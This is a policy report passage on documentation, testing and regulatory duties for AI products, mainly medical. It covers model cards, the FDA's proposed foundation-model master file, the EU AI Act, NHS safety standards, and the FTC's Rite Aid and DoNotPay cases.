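Developers often leave the most useful fields blank. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined cards on Hugging Face in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. About three quarters of the cards had a section on training, but only about 17% described limitations and about 15% reported an evaluation. Many models on the site are experiments that no hospital would use, so these figures probably understate how well companies document their commercial products. Still, a maker that starts from a downloaded model can't assume that anyone has documented its weaknesses.

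Large developers disclose more, although the amount varies widely. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford University, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, but the project had changed its indicators and added companies, so changes in company behaviour don't fully explain the fall. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. The missing information about training data matters most to the sorter's maker, who needs it to check whether the data overlaps with public medical tests.

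The public summaries of AI medical devices that have passed FDA review often omit how well the device performed and whom it was tested on. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on a 17-point transparency scale and found an average of 3.3. More than half gave no measure of performance. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) found that, across 692 devices, only 3.6% of summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their age. If a summary leaves out age, a hospital with many patients over 75 cannot tell from it whether the device was tested on people that old.

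When the summary leaves this information out, the hospital has to ask whether the maker ran the test, because the FDA may have received the results privately.

Public summaries can also leave out what kind of model a device uses. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* found only two 510(k) summaries that used the term "foundation model" as of 1 May 2026, a low count that is unsurprising because most AI devices on the market are narrow tools. But in one of the paper's examples, the FDA summary of Aidoc's software for detecting rib fractures refers only to "deep learning", while the company credited its CARE1 foundation model in a press release. A hospital that read only the FDA summary would not know to ask how Aidoc tests changes to that model.

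Complete cards help only if someone reads them. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that the additions were moderately associated with more downloads. This suggests people notice cards when they choose a model, but it doesn't show that they choose better. The Workado case is discouraging because the model's public page already contradicted the company's advertising. A deployer should therefore record who read the card, what they concluded, and which tests they added because of it.

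### The FDA's master file proposal

A product maker can't document what the model developer keeps secret. In August 2026, the FDA suggested a voluntary, confidential file, called a Foundation Model Device Master File, that would partly address this problem. The model developer or a cloud company that hosts the model could submit one. FDA reviewers could read the file when a device maker refers to it with the holder's permission, but the device maker might never see it.

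According to Hall Render, the file could cover:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and failure modes
- results on health benchmarks, including results for subgroups
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

MedTech Dive quotes Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, who compares the idea to an arrangement for drugs. The manufacturer of a gel capsule may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy it, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess a drug that uses it. The comparison explains the confidentiality well, but a capsule does much the same thing in every drug, while a language model's behaviour depends on the prompt, documents and filters that each maker adds.

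That dependence is the main reason a file would not authorise any use. Wilson Sonsini notes that a foundation model's benchmark results alone are unlikely to show that a device built on it performs competently. Even if a file's claim that the general model recognises suicidal messages were accurate, the sorter's own filter could still hide those messages from the nurse.

If twenty companies build devices on the same model, the developer could describe the model's training data once in a file instead of answering twenty sets of questions, and reviewers would have one consistent account. Reviewers could also request tests for weaknesses disclosed in the file. If the model had done poorly on messages from people with limited English, for example, a reviewer could ask a maker to test how its device performs for those people.

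How much the FDA would learn depends on what developers submit. Covington reports that they could submit their information as model cards. If a developer sent only the card it had already published, the FDA would learn nothing that the hospital couldn't already read. The valuable information is what companies rarely publish, such as failure modes in healthcare and commitments to give notice of updates.

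The FDA doubts that developers would volunteer this information. Innolitics reports that in Question 25 of its discussion paper, the agency refers to a "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Device makers may be a small share of a large developer's customers, and a file would take staff time, prompt questions from a regulator and perhaps commit the developer to giving update notices it would rather avoid. Innolitics thinks disclosure could become a selling point, because device makers would prefer a model that makes FDA review easier. That is plausible where developers compete for medical customers. But a developer whose model performs poorly for some group of patients has the least reason to file, so a voluntary scheme could miss the models that reviewers most need to know about.

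### Voluntary or compulsory disclosure

Companies object mainly to revealing trade secrets. Delaney, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce about a separate FDA pilot, argues that companies should never have to disclose source code, model weights or proprietary training data to take part. Delaney accepts model cards and validation summaries, but wants the pilot to remain voluntary and not become a standard that applies elsewhere. CTA, the trade association for the U.S. consumer technology industry, asks the FDA to check whether existing oversight covers generative AI devices before adding requirements, and to avoid rules that block new uses.

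The trade-secret objection is strong for weights and source code, which a competitor could copy and a hospital could do little with. It is much weaker for test results, known failures and update notices, which a deployer needs and which reveal little about how to build the model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) itself says that evaluation should identify where a system performs reliably, where it doesn't, what remains uncertain and what safeguards it needs. A product card covering these points would answer most of a hospital's questions without exposing a trade secret. Training data falls in between. A developer can describe the data's sources, or check whether a maker's test cases overlap with it, without handing over the dataset.

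Others want the FDA to set minimum requirements. According to RAPS, the American College of Radiology told the agency that base foundation models will need appropriate documentation and transparency. The college also asked for a standard framework with minimum requirements for the diversity of training data, which a regulator could apply only if someone had to describe the data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons for foundation models from the FDA's oversight of the life sciences. The FDA doesn't approve a drug if the company withholds required evidence, which gives the company a stronger reason to disclose than any voluntary system could.

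The record of voluntary disclosure supports a compulsory minimum. When a developer scores 14 out of 100, even a careful product maker has little to work from. But the public summaries of FDA-reviewed devices are also thin, so an official process doesn't guarantee useful public documents. A disclosure requirement would have to specify the information deployers need, such as the number of test cases, the patients in them and the errors found.

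The EU already requires providers to disclose some of this information. Article 53 of the AI Act, which has applied to new models since August 2025, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal duties. An annex sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. A voluntary code of practice for these providers adds a deadline for answering requests for further information, normally 14 days.

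In the EU, the sorter's maker would receive the information directly and could use it to design better tests. In the US, the FDA's reviewers would receive it instead, possibly in more detail, and the maker might learn about a weakness only from the reviewers' questions. Neither arrangement sends anything to the hospital, which depends on the maker to pass the information on.

Trade secret protections also limit the EU duty, and it exempts many models released under free and open-source licences, although not the most powerful ones. The annex doesn't require results on medical tasks. A developer could describe its training data as "publicly available web pages and licensed text", and the sorter's maker would know little more about whether the model can recognise a blood clot.

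### What a document can prove

A signed and dated card proves that a company made certain claims about a certain version. A hospital can write the card into its contract, and a regulator can compare it with the company's advertising, as the FTC did with Workado's claims. A card can also let a deployer rule out a product without testing it. For example, a children's hospital can reject a product if its card lists messages about children as out of scope.

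The card can't prove that the claims are true. For that, the hospital needs something it can check.

| Claim on the sorter's card | What the hospital could check |
|---|---|
| "Uses this dated version of the general model" | The version recorded in the software's logs for a sample of messages |
| "Trained on 10,000 messages from two hospitals" | Whether the maker can trace fifty random messages to the original exports |
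| "Missed 4 of 80 urgent messages" | The saved outputs and the clinicians' labels, and then a test on the hospital's own messages |
| "Tested on all common subjects" | The coverage grid, including its empty cells |
| "A nurse reads every routine message by the next day" | The times at which nurses opened a sample of those messages |

The maker may refuse the access that some checks need because the test messages belong to another hospital's patients. In that case, an independent auditor could examine the messages and the maker's internal audit trail under a confidentiality agreement, and report whether the count is right.

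The hospital can always test the most important claim on its own patients. If the sorter misses 5% of urgent messages, a sample of 80 urgent messages would include ten or more misses less than 1% of the time. A hospital that finds that many therefore has good reason to reject the card's figure for its own patients, even if the maker reported its test honestly. The hospital gets about 80 urgent messages a day, so it could collect the sample in one day, though spreading it over several weeks would give a better mix of patients and staff.

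## What regulators can require, and from whom

A hospital can refuse to buy the message sorter if the maker won't show its test records, but it usually can't compel the maker to hand them over. Some regulators can, but their powers depend on the country, what the product does and whether an organisation developed the model, made the product or only uses it. Many of the most detailed documents about testing AI are drafts or non-binding advice, and some of the strongest powers come from consumer laws that are much older than chatbots.

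### Which software counts as a medical device

The FDA can demand evidence only for software that meets the legal definition of a device. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the kinds of software that Congress has excluded from that definition: administrative support for a health facility, help with a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of certain data. The FDA therefore can't require evidence that a tool for scheduling operating rooms works.

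Congress also excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on how it interprets this exclusion. Software must meet all four of the law's criteria to avoid regulation, as Covington explains. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the sorter.

| Criterion | Does the message sorter meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors | Yes, it reads only text |
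| It displays or analyses medical information | Probably, since patients write about their symptoms |
| It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Arguably; a nurse receives the label, but the label concerns the order of reading and not a treatment |
| The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on it | Probably not; the label comes without reasons, and a nurse may not open a routine message until the next day |

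The FDA says a professional may have no chance to review a recommendation when the decision is time-critical. It has not defined "time-critical", but a label that decides whether a nurse reads about chest pain within the hour probably qualifies. The FDA already regulates software that moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list, so ordering a queue by medical urgency can be a device function, even if the maker considers it only administration. That software analyses images, however, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. A maker in doubt should ask the FDA before launch.

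The January guidance relaxed one rule. In 2022 the FDA expected exempt software to offer clinicians a list of options. It will now tolerate a single recommendation, such as one particular drug, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA calls this enforcement discretion, meaning it reads the law as before but doesn't intend to act against such products. It gave no test for "clinically appropriate", so makers have to judge that themselves. A hospital that buys such a tool should not assume the FDA has seen any evidence about it.

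Covington also points out that the guidance covers only tools for health professionals, so it sets no new policy for makers of symptom checkers and health chatbots for patients. Covington adds that the document does not explain how generative AI could meet the four criteria, although the FDA had presented it as guidance about AI.

### What the FDA can demand from a device maker

Once software counts as a device, the FDA has considerable power over its maker. The maker of a moderate-risk device normally has to go through the 510(k) route, as UpDoc's did, and the maker of a high-risk device has to produce clinical evidence. Reviewers can ask for more information and refuse the application if they don't get it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026. In March 2026 the FDA gave RecovryAI's patient-facing generative AI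 product a "breakthrough" designation, which brings closer contact with reviewers but does not let the company sell it as an authorised device.

After launch, the maker must keep design and complaint records that FDA inspectors can read, and must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals have a narrower duty. They must tell the FDA and the maker when a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, and tell the maker when it may have caused or contributed to a serious injury. If nobody connects a patient's death with a message in the routine queue, the hospital has nothing to report. The FDA has no general power to make hospitals look for such cases or test a device on their own patients before using it.

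The FDA's most detailed account of what makers of AI devices should submit is still its January 2025 draft guidance on lifecycle management, the source of the earlier list of questions about data. The Federal Register notice (2025) describes the draft as "not final nor is it for implementation at this time". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency moved finishing it from the previous year's second-tier priorities to the top tier for fiscal 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027. The agency also added a plan to draft guidance on generative AI. No final version of the lifecycle guidance seems to have appeared since.

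Even the final version of the document would not be binding, because FDA guidance only gives recommendations. A maker may depart from it if it can satisfy the law in another way. But a reviewer who doubts that the sorter's test messages resemble those from the hospital's patients can ask for the comparison under existing law, whether or not guidance mentions it. The draft is therefore a good guide to what a reviewer might ask, but an auditor shouldn't describe a missing item as a breach of the law.

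People disagree about whether these powers are enough. A 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the changes in law it would need to oversee AI devices as it thinks best. Congress later ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor such devices after launch. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, argued that the FDA already had enough power both before and after launch, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update the routes by which devices reach the market.

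The 2026 discussion paper's idea of testing a device's clinical competence resembles the way states license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. That concern is reasonable for software that acts alone but weaker for the sorter, because a nurse still reads every message and the maker sells a tool with one stated function.

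### The EU's division between provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a system's provider from its deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its professional work. For the sorter, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital, so "deployer" has a narrower meaning in the Act than it usually has in this report.

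The Act places most duties on providers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, assess people's credit, decide on public benefits or triage emergency patients, as well as AI in products that already need outside certification, such as medical devices.

| Subject | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Runs a risk management process throughout the system's life | Follows the instructions; some deployers also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights |
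| Data | Makes sure that training and test data suit the purpose | Makes sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Testing | Shows that accuracy and robustness are appropriate, and states the accuracy in the instructions | No general duty to repeat the tests |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns people with the competence and authority to do so |
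| Records | Keeps technical documentation and builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| After launch | Monitors performance and reports serious incidents | Monitors use, stops if it sees a serious risk and informs the provider |

The third row matters most for a hospital. A deployer that follows the instructions could comply without measuring how many of its own patients' urgent messages the sorter misses. The Act requires the deployer to monitor the system but doesn't specify a sample size or an error rate at which to stop using it.

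A deployer becomes a provider, with all the duties in the middle column, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially changes such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that the use becomes high-risk. Suppose a hospital buys a general office assistant for summarising meetings, and a manager writes a prompt that makes it rank emergency patients. The hospital has changed the purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier normally has to cooperate and pass on technical information. But if the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it doesn't have to hand over its documentation, and the hospital could then be unable to complete the file regulators require.

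A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can also become the provider of one, a role with separate duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning a large model on 10,000 messages uses a tiny fraction of that, so the sorter's maker would still be the provider only of a system.

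None of the high-risk duties in the table applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives both dates. The sorter could fall under either date, depending on whether regulators treat it as emergency triage, a medical device or both. Authorities will be able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. The maximum is lower for small companies.

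Medical software is still regulated during the delay because EU device law already requires clinical evidence and monitoring after launch, and outside certification for qualifying devices. No equivalent product rules apply to a bank that screens job applicants, so until December 2027 an auditor there has to work with data protection and anti-discrimination law.

### Rules for the organisation that uses the product

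England puts a direct duty on hospitals. The National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that put the software into use. Under DCB0160, an NHS hospital has to appoint a registered clinician with suitable training as its clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case before the software goes live. It has to revisit this work when a change to the software could affect safety.

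The sorter's log might begin with the hazard "urgent message waits in the routine queue". The safety officer would list the causes, such as a missed symptom or a failed connection, rate the harm and its likelihood, and record what reduces the risk. The rating would have to reflect local facts that the maker can't know, such as whether anyone watches the urgent queue during lunch. DCB0160 is an official information standard, so it isn't optional for NHS organisations. The current version dates from 2018, but NHS England has been reviewing it, so a hospital should check whether it has been replaced.

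A hospital can satisfy such a rule with paperwork alone. No outside body has to approve the safety case before launch, and a busy hospital could copy the manufacturer's hazard log under its own name. Requiring a named clinician partly addresses this, because one identifiable person has to defend the decision. An inspector can do more by choosing one hazard and asking to see its control working. If unlabelled messages go to the urgent queue according to the log, the inspector can send one and check that it arrives there.

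Banks in the United States have been checking models for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, SR 11-7, that became the standard reference. The agencies asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers examine its logic, compare its predictions with what happened and keep monitoring it. A bank that bought a model from a supplier still had to do this work, and was supposed to ask the supplier for test evidence and then check the model on its own customers.

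In April 2026, federal bank regulators replaced that guidance with a version aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new version still covers conventional credit-scoring models but excludes generative AI, so a bank can't rely on it for rules on using a chatbot to advise customers. Supervisors keep their general power to act against unsafe practices, and some older duties apply whatever the technology. For example, a lender that turns someone down must be able to give the specific main reasons, even if a supplier's model made the assessment.

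US federal agencies have stricter rules for their own systems. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Its presumed examples include diagnosing patients and assessing their risk. For each such use, an agency has to:

- test the system before launch under conditions that reflect its real use
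- write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data and the expected benefits
- monitor the system for changes and harmful effects
- train the people who operate and oversee it
- offer those affected a way to appeal, where appropriate

If the agency can't inspect a supplier's model, it has to test it from outside, for example by sending it queries and examining the answers. This partly answers the secrecy objection, because an agency can measure how often the sorter misses emergencies without seeing its weights. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver.

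A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would therefore have to test the sorter before using it, but a private hospital might not. The memorandum doesn't apply to cities either, so it would not have stopped New York's business chatbot. Its main weakness is that agencies largely enforce it on themselves, and the official who can waive the rules may work for the same department as the one who wants the system.

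Private hospitals do face an anti-discrimination rule, which the US health department issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It requires health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools used in patient care that rely on characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Law360 quoted Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, who complained that if an algorithm discriminates, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now". The complaint has merit, since the clinician usually can't see the maker's test results for each group of patients. But the rule requires only reasonable efforts, and requesting those results would be an obvious first step. The rule also covers only discrimination, so a sorter that missed emergencies equally often in every group would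 not break it.

### Rite Aid and DoNotPay: evidence after the fact

The Federal Trade Commission doesn't approve products before launch. It can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices afterwards, demand documents and seek an order that lasts for years. Two settlements show what it expected companies to have known.

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The system compared shoppers' faces with a database of people the company suspected of theft or other trouble, and alerted staff to matches. Staff followed some shoppers, searched them or called the police. In a complaint filed in December 2023, the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, including one that led staff to stop and search an 11-year-old girl, and that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black or Asian neighbourhoods.

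According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or asked the supplier about test results. One supplier's contract disclaimed any promise that the product was accurate. Staff added blurred pictures from security cameras and phones to the database, and nobody tracked how often the alerts were wrong. Over five days, one database entry produced more than 900 alerts in more than 130 stores across the country. No shopper could have been in all those stores, so counting alerts per person would have revealed the fault.

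The system could have had a high accuracy score and still been unsafe. Suppose 1,000 people enter a store each day, the system wrongly matches one in 1,000, and someone who is in the database comes in once a month. Staff will see about 30 false alerts a month and at most one correct one. On a test with equal numbers of listed and unlisted faces, the same system could score above 99% accuracy, even though about 97% of its alerts in the store would be wrong.

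The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to delete the pictures it had collected and any models built from them. If Rite Aid later wanted to use a similar system, it would have to test the system under conditions close to real use, with separate checks for different groups of people, before launch and at least once a year afterwards. It would have to shut the system down if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped the programme years earlier. The chain closed its last stores in 2025, so the settlement now matters mainly to other companies, as a description of adequate testing.

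DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The service offered to write legal documents and check a small business's website for legal violations. The FTC's 2024 complaint alleged that the company had never tested whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to assess it. DoNotPay did not admit the allegations, but the final order of 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has adequate evidence.

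DoNotPay's claim determined how it should have been tested. The company could have taken 200 customer requests, had licensed lawyers answer the same ones, and asked other lawyers to grade both sets of answers, mixed together, without knowing their origin. Counting satisfied customers would not have tested the claim, because someone who receives a badly drafted contract may not find out until a dispute years later.

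The two cases rest on different parts of the law. The FTC called DoNotPay's claim to its customers deceptive, as it did Workado's claim about its AI detector. It called Rite Aid's conduct unfair. Conduct can be unfair without any false advertising if it causes a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An organisation that buys a product and uses it carelessly can therefore be liable even if its supplier wrote all the software.

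This power has large gaps. The FTC's general authority doesn't cover banks, and it covers few of the nonprofit and public hospitals that treat most US patients. State attorneys general can fill some of these gaps with their own consumer laws, as Texas did with Pieces Technologies. Enforcement also depends on the government's priorities. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after reconsidering the case in light of the administration's AI policy. Orders also always come after the harm, as when the FTC ordered Rite Aid to delete photographs after a child had already been searched.

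### An evidence file

An auditor who waits for a complaint may find that the model version is no longer available and that nobody saved the outputs. The deployer should therefore assemble a file before launch and keep it current. The last column of the table lists powers that exist today, so it omits the postponed EU duties.

| Item | What it shows | Who holds it | How it can mislead | Who can already require it |
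|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use, hazards and pass marks | What the product must do and which errors are tolerable | Product maker | The maker wrote the pass marks after seeing the results | FDA, from the maker of a device |
| Data inventory | Where training and test data came from, and who labelled them | Product maker; model developer for the original training data | The labels record something other than the real outcome | FDA, during its review of a device |
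| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | What the model gained and lost | Product maker | The maker tested one training run and shipped another | FDA can ask during a review; no general rule names it |
| Coverage grid with results | Which situations the tests included, and how many errors occurred in each | Product maker | An average or a merged row hides an untested danger | FDA for devices; M-25-21 requires testing for federal agencies' high-impact uses |
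| Saved outputs and graders' marks | Whether someone else can reproduce the error count | Product maker | Lenient graders passed bad answers | FDA for devices; FTC, when it investigates a claim |
| Study with users | What people do with the output | Product maker or using organisation | Better notes look like better care | FDA, where the device's risk calls for one |
| Local test and safety case | Whether the product works with this site's cases and staff | Using organisation | The site copied the maker's document | DCB0160 in the English NHS; M-25-21 for federal agencies |
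| Log of versions and changes | Which configuration produced which output | Product maker | The developer changed the model without telling the maker | FDA inspectors, from the maker of a device |
| Monitoring and incident records | Whether errors have become more common since launch | Product maker and using organisation | Few complaints look like few errors | FDA, from makers and, for deaths and serious injuries, hospitals; M-25-21 for federal agencies |
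| General model's documentation | The model's known limits, permitted uses and origins | Model developer | Good general scores look like evidence about the product | In the EU, companies that build on the model; regulators there can also ask |

For a private US hospital, the local test is the largest gap in the last column. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025 that recommends local validation and monitoring. A hospital can close the gap itself by refusing to turn on a product until the test is done. It can also require the saved outputs and the log of changes in the purchase contract, which otherwise only a regulator might see.

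The usual objection to such a file is the amount of work it takes. At the hospital with 1,000 messages a day, two nurses would each label the same 1,000 messages for the local test. At a minute and a half per message, that would take about 50 hours in total. Checking 100 routine messages a week would take another 130 hours a year, bringing the total to 180 hours. Nurses there spend about 1,600 hours a year reading the urgent queue, so the testing is an ordinary part of using the product. A hospital with 40 messages a day would need the same 180 hours for tests of the same size, nearly three times the 65 hours or so that its nurses spend on the urgent queue each year. That is a good reason for the smaller hospital to share the testing with other hospitals rather than skip it.

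The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing the file than against keeping it. FDA reviewers already read trade secrets without releasing them, and the EU's AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. The Act lets an authority request a high-risk system's source code only when it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

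A complete file can still describe a bad product, so an auditor can test the file by following one case through every item, such as a patient with signs of a blood clot whose message the sorter labelled routine. The log should show which configuration handled the message, the grid should show how the maker tested such cases, and the incident record should show what someone did afterwards. If the auditor can't trace the case through every item, they have learned more than they would by checking that all ten items are present.

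### Who should have the duty

The comments on the FDA's 2026 paper disagree about who has to produce the evidence and who decides what is enough.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports using the FDA's risk grid to decide how much evidence a product needs, but doesn't want the grid to become a new legal classification. It also fears sharp boundaries where a small change in wording brings a much heavier burden, so it asks for objective criteria and worked examples. That fear is justified, because if a product needed a clinical trial to display "seek care now" but not "many people with these symptoms seek care", makers would choose the vaguer sentence, which could be worse for patients.

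The Chamber also wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies, and objects to treating a tool as riskier merely because patients use it. The FDA needs makers' help because they know a lot about how their products fail. But makers also benefit from tests that their products pass, so regulators should keep control of the pass marks. The Chamber is right that a tool that collects questions for the next appointment is less dangerous than one that changes tonight's dose. But the danger depends on who can catch an error, and often nobody can when a patient uses the tool at home.

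Device makers took a narrower position in response to an earlier FDA request, from 2025, about monitoring AI devices in use. MedTech Dive reported that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association considered "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, lower-risk and thought they might not need monitoring after launch. Olympus, an endoscope maker, wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality systems. The argument about locked models is weak because locking a model stops only one source of drift.

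Hospitals and doctors answered the same request by saying that monitoring is the manufacturer's job, and they said something similar about generative AI in 2026. According to 24x7, a magazine about hospital equipment, the American Hospital Association also wanted the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and fit new requirements into existing rules. The hospitals' argument is strong for the maker's own tests but much weaker for the local test and missed cases. The English standard shows that a health system can give hospitals that duty.

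Patients' interests don't fully match those of either side. A duty on hospitals doesn't help someone who uses a chatbot alone at home, because no organisation is involved in using the product with the patient. Diana Zuckerman's doubts about warning labels apply here too. For consumer products, the maker has to take on all the duties, including studying what users do and looking for harm afterwards.

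Hospitals that build their own AI tools are a separate problem because the same organisation is both maker and user. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed in the journal *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress create specific rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, and that three experts interviewed for the article supported the plan.

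The idea has a precedent in EU device law, which lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without the usual certification. In return, they must have a quality system, document the device, review experience with it and explain why no equivalent product on the market would do. They may not transfer the device to another organisation. Gottlieb's plan would need a similar limit, because a leading medical centre has clinicians to label cases and can track what happens to its patients, while a smaller hospital that installs the same model lacks those advantages. The lighter rules would also need some outside check, because a hospital that has spent two years building a tool is not a neutral judge of it.

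*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, considers companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model. They can make a model more capable or damage its safeguards, which can defeat rules that apply only to the original developer. But these companies are numerous, varied and increasing in number, so regulating all of them directly would be difficult and could discourage useful work. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung expect that regulators will need to make the original developers reduce these risks, for instance by restricting the changes that customers can make. They would add direct rules for downstream companies that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

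Their main concern is severe misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the argument is convincing there because the developer can block some dangerous modifications for every customer at once. It applies poorly to the message sorter, because a developer can't know that "urgent" means within the hour at one hospital and the same day at another, and restricting fine-tuning wouldn't correct a badly written prompt. The large number of product makers is also less of an obstacle in medicine or banking, where a regulator can select companies by what their products do instead of tracking everyone who modifies a model.
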